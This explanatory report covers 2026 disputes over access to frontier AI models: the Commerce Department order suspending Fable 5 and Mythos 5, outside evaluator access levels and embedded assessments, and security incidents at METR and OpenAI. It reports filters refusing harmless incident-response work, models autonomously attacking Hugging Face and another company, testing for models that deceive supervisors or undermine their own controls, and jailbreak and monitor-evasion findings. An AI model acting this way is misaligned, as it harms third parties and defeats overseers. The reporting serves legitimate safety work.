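OpenAI has written that overblocking "creates a security risk of its own", because attackers can turn to other models while defenders wait. Yet it launched GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards that blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also interfere with harmless work, and it let ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

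Anthropic said that with Fable 5.1, people using its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. The reduction reflects both better filtering and a rule change that now allows searches for vulnerabilities, which the earlier filters had blocked.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, ran into this problem while responding to a cyberattack in July 2026. Fortune reported that OpenAI models still under test had planned and carried out the attack by themselves. Hugging Face reported that hosted models refused to help its incident responders. Investigators often need to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, and a filter can misclassify such requests as preparation for another attack.

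Trusted access is supposed to solve this, but an organisation has to arrange it beforehand. OpenAI reviews the application, may ask for proof that the business is genuine, and then has to set up the account. Approved customers can still be blocked, and OpenAI advises them to contact support with the details, which is little help to someone trying to stop an intrusion in progress. The companies could offer a faster route for emergencies, but an attacker could then pretend to be the victim.

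## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

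### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. The US Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, Outlook Business reports.

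The order was technically a licence requirement. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it had to apply for a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", or face criminal and civil penalties. He set no end date. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter.

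The order named only two models, and the others remained available. Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they could still use the older Mythos Preview, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Some companies could therefore still use a model that Anthropic had in April considered too dangerous for the public, while nobody could use Fable 5, which had much stricter filters.

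After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Mythos 5 thus returned before Fable 5, which had more safeguards and remained off.

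The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide in Anthropic's apps and API the next day, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services was to follow, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Subscribers could use up to half their weekly limits on it until 7 July and needed usage credits after that.

In return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious use, to find and fix security weaknesses, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to bring back the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

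Some earlier users of Mythos 5 did not regain access when the licence requirement ended. On 9 July Quartz (2026) still described the model as limited to a narrow set of American organisations, and Anthropic was working with the government to readmit foreign Glasswing partners.

### The reported weakness

Lutnick's first letter gave no reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

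The worry makes sense because Fable and Mythos share a model. If a jailbreak got past Fable's filters on a wide range of requests, any subscriber would have something close to Mythos. Anthropic had also spent two months publicly warning that Mythos-class models could be dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

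Officials may have had other information. The Next Web, citing anonymous sources, mentions a fear that a China-linked group would exploit the weakness. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

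Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. On 12 June the company said this had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest models.

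That is a strong answer to the Amazon report. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. The answer is weaker against the broader worry that somebody would find a better jailbreak. At launch, Anthropic disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute, in a brief first round of testing, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic argued that no developer can rule out such jailbreaks, but that it could make them hard to find and use its stored prompts to catch people who tried.

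The company also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. Anthropic says Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that fairly describes CAISI's view, the old safeguards hardly justified a worldwide shutdown.

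A nationality rule was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The rule makes more sense if the main concern was foreign intelligence services, but a foreign agent could still use an American's account.

### Why nationality was not a setting

Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that it had to disable the models for all customers to ensure compliance, but it did not explain why it couldn't block only foreign nationals. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and The Next Web (2026) gave a similar explanation on 24 June. Anthropic confirmed this on 30 June, saying "we had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

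Anthropic needed to know each user's immigration status and location, so even a passport check would not have been enough. Under the export regulations, a lawful permanent resident of the United States is not a "foreign person". A French engineer with a green card could therefore have used Fable in Boston, while a French colleague on a temporary visa could not. The letter also covered sending the models abroad, so Anthropic might have had to exclude an American citizen working in Paris.

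The information Anthropic had about its users did not reliably establish their citizenship or location. An account gives a name and an email address. A payment card shows where the bank is, but a foreign student in Boston may well have an American card. A network address gives a rough location, which the user can disguise by routing traffic through another country, and it does not show citizenship. Anthropic could have used these signals to block many people abroad, but it would still have been serving foreign nationals inside the United States.

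Business accounts were harder still because many people can use one account. As an illustration, if 5% of staff at American companies were foreign persons, distributed at random, a team of 20 would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none, and a team of 100 would have about a 0.6% chance. Almost every large customer would have had to identify the foreign persons on its staff before Anthropic could safely restore that customer's access.

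A permission list covers accounts, models and routes, but a nationality rule depends on the person using the account, and the server doesn't have that information. Anthropic could have started collecting documents to check nationality, but it had an hour and a half to comply, and it described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Mistakes carried criminal penalties, so shutting off access for everyone was the only sure way to comply.

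### What each route would have needed

Individual subscribers were the easiest outside customers to check, since each account normally has one user. Anthropic could have kept Fable off by default and given people access as they proved their status and location. This would have taken time and excluded many eligible people who lacked the right documents or didn't want to share them.

API customers would have had to do much of the checking themselves. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that internal tools, sales platforms, coding software and autonomous agents may all use a model. A foreign employee could use Fable through one of these without logging in to Claude. The customer would have had to find every such tool and block foreign staff and contractors from using Fable through it. If the customer sold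 a product built on Fable, it would have had to check that product's users too. Anthropic would mostly have had to rely on the customer's own account of these checks.

The duty for cloud resellers would have depended on who ran the service. Where Amazon ran the model on Bedrock, Anthropic could not have screened out foreign nationals even with a complete list of Americans, because it sees none of the users' requests. A reseller running the model in a foreign data centre would also have needed to run it in the United States instead, because the weights would have been abroad. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that a managed service might keep sending requests to a suspended model, and advised them to check alternative model names and fallback settings.

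Foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff were probably the easiest to identify, because American employers already have to check that each worker may legally work in the country. Blocking them would still have meant changing permissions in every internal tool that ran either model. Rozenshtein noted that the restriction might also shut out researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

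Vendors usually hold contractors' employment records, so Anthropic would have needed each vendor to confirm its workers' nationalities. It would also have needed vendors to stop workers from sharing access. Bloomberg reported that in the April case, several people used Mythos Preview through one contractor's access, so Anthropic could have known an account holder's nationality without knowing who was using the model.

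The second letter avoided most of these problems for Mythos 5. Once Commerce had approved an organisation, its foreign employees could use the model, so Anthropic's servers only had to recognise the organisation's account. As quoted by Axios, the exemption mentioned foreign employees but not foreign contractors, so it was less clear whether contractors could use the model.

### Identity checks since the order

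Anthropic asks some users for identification, but it planned this before the order. Gizmodo reports that the company announced identity checks through Persona in April and updated its privacy policy on 8 June, with the update taking effect a month later. Techzine reported that the change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions, and suggested that Anthropic might be trying to bring Fable back. Anthropic said the policy had nothing to do with its newest models. The Miami Herald reports that the company described the change as a way for a small group of users to appeal after it had flagged their accounts.

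Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes wider uses of identity checks, including before someone can use certain capabilities. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a selfie. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, and an American driving licence generally doesn't prove citizenship, so the process confirms a user's identity but doesn't separate Americans from foreign nationals.

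Anthropic announced no nationality check when it restored Fable 5, and it didn't need one because the licence requirement was gone. If Commerce reimposed the rule, Anthropic could start screening individual subscribers with its existing checks, provided it also asked for proof of immigration status. Those checks would be of little use for a company account with a thousand users.

### Whether remote use is an export

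Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it notify a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support for that second concern, but it knew of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person worldwide on those grounds.

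The larger doubt is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably qualify, but a Fable user receives only answers, while the weights stay on the server.

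Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the model. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014 reached a similar conclusion about remote use of software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

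Commerce could argue that prolonged access gives away part of the model through distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from the compiled version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule excludes compiled code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing compiled code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chatting with a model one.

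Commerce might have a stronger argument if it focused on the model's output. If Fable gave a foreign user instructions for a controlled cyberweapon, the answer might count as regulated technology. Rozenshtein thought this arguable, and he considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But most answers contain no such technology. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

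Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded its legal authority. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the case after access returned. The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export.

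### OpenAI's list of approved customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a limited group of partners, who could use them through the API and Codex. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request. It had told the government who the partners were.

There were roughly 20 of these customers at first. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. They also say customers needed government clearance, which is stronger than the wording of OpenAI's announcement.

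This restriction was far easier to apply than the one on Fable. OpenAI needed only an ordinary permission list to give about 20 known customers access to a new model, and nobody lost a service they already relied on. OpenAI announced no rule about the nationality of its partners' employees.

OpenAI nevertheless objected to making the arrangement "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because it thought this was the best way to get a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI runs its own approval lists for sensitive cybersecurity work, so it evidently doesn't object to such lists in general. But this arrangement gave the government a say in who could use a general-purpose model, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to want that to end.

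Critics were more worried about the lack of rules. Roytburg and Nolan report complaints that the system had no published criteria and no way to appeal, so officials could favour one company over another. Representative Lori Trahan told the Associated Press that the administration was choosing who got access "company by company". The delay did give the government time for testing. CAISI ran the tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them.

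OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing of new models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. Later that month, however, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI could have refused the government's request in June, but it had just seen Commerce force its main competitor to withdraw two models.

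## Access for outside evaluators before release

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4, and CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 continued that practice. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as planning laboratory work or attacking computer systems, and for signs that a model might deceive the people supervising it. They usually need an access path that customers don't have, often with the filters switched off, so anyone who stole that access could also use the model without its filters.

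### What an ordinary account would miss

When an evaluator tests a model through a customer account, a low score could mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability or only that its safeguards worked. A low cap on requests can also hide an ability. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of its attempts, and the evaluator can make only 50. The chance of seeing no successes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the model also refuses half the time, the chance rises to about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). With 500 attempts and no refusals, it falls to about 1 in 24,000. This is why testers ask for helpful-only versions and higher request limits.

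Testers also ask to read the model's reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers often hide the raw text from customers. This text can help an evaluator tell whether the model failed at a task, refused it or did badly on purpose. It may also show that the model suspected it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, raised concerns about this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in tests, but that result is less reassuring if it knew it was being tested.

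Evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because companies use their models internally long before the public does. A misaligned model could tamper with its successor during that time. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which an evaluator can't learn by sending prompts.

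Apollo's example is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said the attack came from an internal test without production classifiers, and that one of the models involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release. An evaluation tied to a public launch would not have covered that prototype. An evaluator inside the company might have seen it, but only if the company had included it in the assignment.

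### Three levels of access

In their January 2026 paper on tests for dangerous abilities, Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model from information about it and from the time available for testing. They combine the three into access levels, abbreviated AL:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the company explains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read answers and raw reasoning, try early and helpful-only versions, switch classifiers on and off | The model's standing instructions, a broad outline of its training data, its safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
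| AL2 | Also retrain the model on the evaluator's own data, change how it picks words, see the probability of each word and the classifiers' responses | Also detailed test methods and the settings used in the released product | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations, retrain it towards a goal of the evaluator's choice, examine the classifiers directly | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the rules for staff access | More than 20 working days |

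The paper calls AL1 "black-box" access because the evaluator can't see inside the model. AL2 is grey-box and AL3 is white-box.

AL2 lets evaluators see word probabilities, which makes rare behavior easier to measure. If a model starts a harmful answer with a particular word once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only read answers would need tens of thousands of requests to measure this. One who can see the probabilities could read the figure from a single response. But outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of the model's design, which developers want to keep from competitors. Retraining has a similar trade-off, because it can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed, but the data and methods that succeed would also be useful to an attacker.

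AL3 carries the greatest risk to trade secrets and, in some circumstances, to the weights. But misuse risk increases most at AL1, which already includes a helpful-only model with its classifiers off. Someone who stole an AL1 account could ask that model for help with a cyberattack, and would have little use for its internal calculations. Companies therefore need strong security even for AL1, which sounds like the most modest level.

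Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement. They thought companies could already offer AL2 safely. In January they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

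To reduce the risks, they recommend keeping the weights on the developer's servers and offering the deeper tools through an API. They also suggest confidentiality agreements, encrypted file transfers, separation of duties, and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. For work that must be done in person, a company could screen and escort visitors and provide a room where they can read documents but not remove them. The authors borrow many of these measures from other industries, including finance and medicine, where inspectors routinely see confidential material.

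### How government institutes get the models

Government testers have mostly relied on developers to share models voluntarily. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. (US AISI was CAISI's earlier name.) The institutes ran separate tests covering biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards.

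OpenAI described a similar arrangement in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The company said it had worked with both governments' institutes and with independent groups such as METR and Apollo. Outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final release candidates.

To test the filters, the institutes need more than a working model. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with information such as the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. A score is more useful than a yes or no. If rewording a prompt lowers its risk score from 0.9 to 0.6, the tester knows that the new wording helps, even if the filter still blocks it. The same information would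 help a criminal, so the institutes have to protect their notes as carefully as their accounts.

Outside evaluators have often had only a short time with a model before release. Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European code. With so little time, testers mostly reuse existing tests and can't investigate odd results or repeat failed runs.

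Developers also keep changing a model and its safeguards until launch, so testers may never check the final version, as happened to the British institute with GPT-5.5's safeguards. A longer testing period doesn't fully solve this, because the model can change a good deal in 20 working days. Institutes could do most of their work on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one, but the developer would have to leave time for that.

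### METR's team inside Anthropic

METR has also tested models shortly before launch, and its *Updates* includes summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, unconnected to a launch, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning.

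In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish all the evidence behind its safety decisions because some of it would help attackers or competitors. METR would examine that evidence and publish its own conclusions.

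Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team has, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk. Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

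Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't send its examiners away, Anthropic hosts METR by choice. METR also relies on AI companies for access to their models, and at least one has let it use them for free. Critics of the arrangement worry about conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

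METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The limits on redaction were looser this time. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

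Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since a report on how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain trade secrets. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts would be most useful where the evidence is ambiguous, but they cannot check METR's interpretation of material they have not seen.

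Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, both of which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeating a test is difficult when only a few people can reach the model. A second evaluator with similar access could check the most important results.

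### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company provides a secure environment on its premises and has set procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

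Each assessor's access depends on the questions it is studying. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this access may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. This includes checking whether training rewards such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected public and unreleased models, relevant training data, records from its monitoring systems, and computing power for independent tests.

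METR's first assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful work. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and can test checkpoints and read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring again. In an earlier three-week exercise, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

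Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine whether the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended).

Goodfire specialises in the internal workings of models. Its researchers will use its own software to analyse OpenAI's models, so they will have at least partial AL3 access. They will publish some findings but report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public a weaker independent check than an assessment written for publication.

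Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or careless remarks, but it also gives the company considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

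NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested, and Mowshowitz also concludes that it falls short. By 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

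The complaint conflicts with standard security advice to keep access narrow. But the company decides what access an evaluator's task requires, and it may have reasons other than security for withholding something. Apollo's right to describe the limits publicly helps readers distinguish a finding that the models are safe from an evaluation too limited to determine whether they are.

### Attacks on an evaluator

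Evaluators hold access keys that criminals would like to have. In a post on 31 August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from that spring. It rates keys to public models as fairly low in sensitivity, but considers a key sensitive if it gives access to a non-public model, shows hidden reasoning or removes production safeguards.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app on that server disabled the login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole an API key and used it to spend about $600,000 in credits on public models over three weeks. The key did not give the attacker access to sensitive models because the researcher had no access to them.

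METR was slow to notice the misuse of its key because its ordinary work looks similar. It sends huge numbers of requests, and its tests of pre-release models often produce odd errors. Some users of its usage dashboard also couldn't see requests that had hit rate limits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to draw attention, and METR couldn't cap spending on the key. Anyone who steals an evaluator's key also gets the high limits the evaluator needs for its work.

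In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The attackers probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public website could have let outsiders read some unpublished test results. The database holding them was supposed to contain only results from less sensitive models, but somebody had accidentally included some from sensitive ones. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had used it.

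The bug could have exposed sensitive models' outputs but did not let anyone send them new requests. It still shows that sorting information by sensitivity works only if people put it in the right place. In February, METR (2026) had already described a strict system with six levels of confidentiality, in which only researchers directly involved with a non-public model knew about that model and discussed it by code name.

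A poorly isolated test can also let a model reach outside systems. In August, Meta said that Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured a test and accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. This is Meta's account of a supplier's mistake, but it shows that evaluators have to contain the model as well as keep intruders away from it.

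### Which protections are in use

With named accounts, a company can see which person sent a request. METR manages its staff's logins centrally and requires strong authentication. But the key stolen in March belonged to METR's general account for public models, so the thief's requests would have looked to the developer like METR's own. If developers gave each researcher a separate key, they could spot an unusual user more easily and cancel one key without stopping everyone's work. Sharing would remain a risk, as with the contractor's access to Mythos Preview in April.

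Since the attacks, METR has made its credentials expire sooner. The expiring accounts that Charnock and colleagues propose would suit fixed-length pilots, such as Transluce's six-week one. Expiry alone might not have stopped the March theft, because the attacker had set up continuing access to the server and could have taken each new key as it arrived. Expiry would work better for an account that someone forgets to close after a project.

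Companies already use controlled machines. Anthropic supplies METR's team with hardware, OpenAI has its on-site environment, and METR keeps its public applications separate from its internal systems. A developer could go further and accept an evaluator's key only from approved machines, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber by requiring registered network addresses. The key stolen in March would then not have worked on a personal server, and the researcher would have learned this before the thief tried to use it.

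Evaluators who work on the developer's machines may be unable to install their own tools, and the developer could watch how they design a test. If the developer then adjusted the model to do well on that test, the result would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Evaluators could reduce this risk by keeping some test questions on their own systems until the day they use them.

Supervised sessions are still mainly a proposal. Charnock and colleagues take the idea of escorts and reading rooms from other industries, where a few inspectors examine documents or equipment. Supervision could work for reading sensitive training records, but it makes little sense for automated tests that send thousands of prompts overnight, because a supervisor could not follow them. A supervisor from the company might also discourage employees from speaking frankly to an evaluator.

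METR now records more of its database queries and API use, watches for unusual activity on its keys, and has added spending alerts where it can. The audit trails that Charnock and colleagues recommend would also let a developer see what an evaluator had opened or run. After the March theft, though, it was hard to tell a thief's heavy use from a researcher's. An evaluator could tell the developer beforehand which models it will test, on which days and with roughly how many requests. Both organisations could then get an alert when someone uses a key outside that plan, and a quick call would usually settle whether the cause was a change of schedule or a theft.

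## Staff accounts at OpenAI and the sign-on weakness of July 2026

An AI company's employees can use models and read internal material that customers never see, which is why outside evaluators have asked for similar access. Employees' access also makes their accounts worth stealing. On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron, who were looking for flaws to report, broke into OpenAI's community help forum. From there they got into employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after hearing from them.

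### What a staff login opens

An OpenAI staff account may give access to unreleased models, internal test results or the code behind the products, depending on the person's job. OpenAI also does some internal work with reduced safeguards. During the serious test incident of July 2026, for example, it was running its models without production classifiers.

Most large companies use single sign-on, in which an employee logs in once to a central identity service. When the employee opens the company's chat app or code repository, that application sends them to the identity service, which returns a token, a short piece of signed data that identifies them. The application checks the signature and lets them in without handling their password.

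This makes staff logins easier to manage, but a flaw in the central service can expose everything connected to it.

Users can also link ChatGPT or Codex to other services so that the AI can work in them. 李 reports in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that Hacktron warned the affected accounts might have links to GitHub, Slack, Google Drive and email. An intruder who controls such an account can tell the AI to fetch files from a linked service without logging in to that service.

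### From the forum to the code

The researchers started looking at the forum on 23 July, according to *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026). The forum runs on Discourse, open-source forum software that many organisations use. Hacktron found a flaw in how the forum handled uploaded files and used it to take control of the server. A corrected version of the faulty component already existed, but its developers had not marked the correction as a security fix, and the forum still used an older version.

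A second flaw, in OpenAI's own single sign-on, let the researchers use their control of the forum to get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to it (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*). Some of those people worked for OpenAI, and one had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub. Without this flaw, control of the forum should have had little effect on OpenAI's internal systems.

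Hacktron used that employee's Codex account to create a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in an internal repository, then stopped. Trent writes that the researchers chose this to prove their access without reading any source code.

Reports differ on how many employees were affected. Bradbury describes access to one employee's account, while The Hacker News, a security news site, reports several. Hacktron's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), refers to "multiple OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts". The researchers probably got into several accounts and used one of them to reach the code.

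李, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Hacktron team could read OpenAI's private code and submit changes to it. Read access is more worrying, because an intruder could have copied code at once. An intruder could also have proposed a change under an employee's name, and a busy reviewer might have trusted it. But colleagues normally review a proposed change before it becomes part of a product, so the demonstration doesn't show that Hacktron could have altered ChatGPT.

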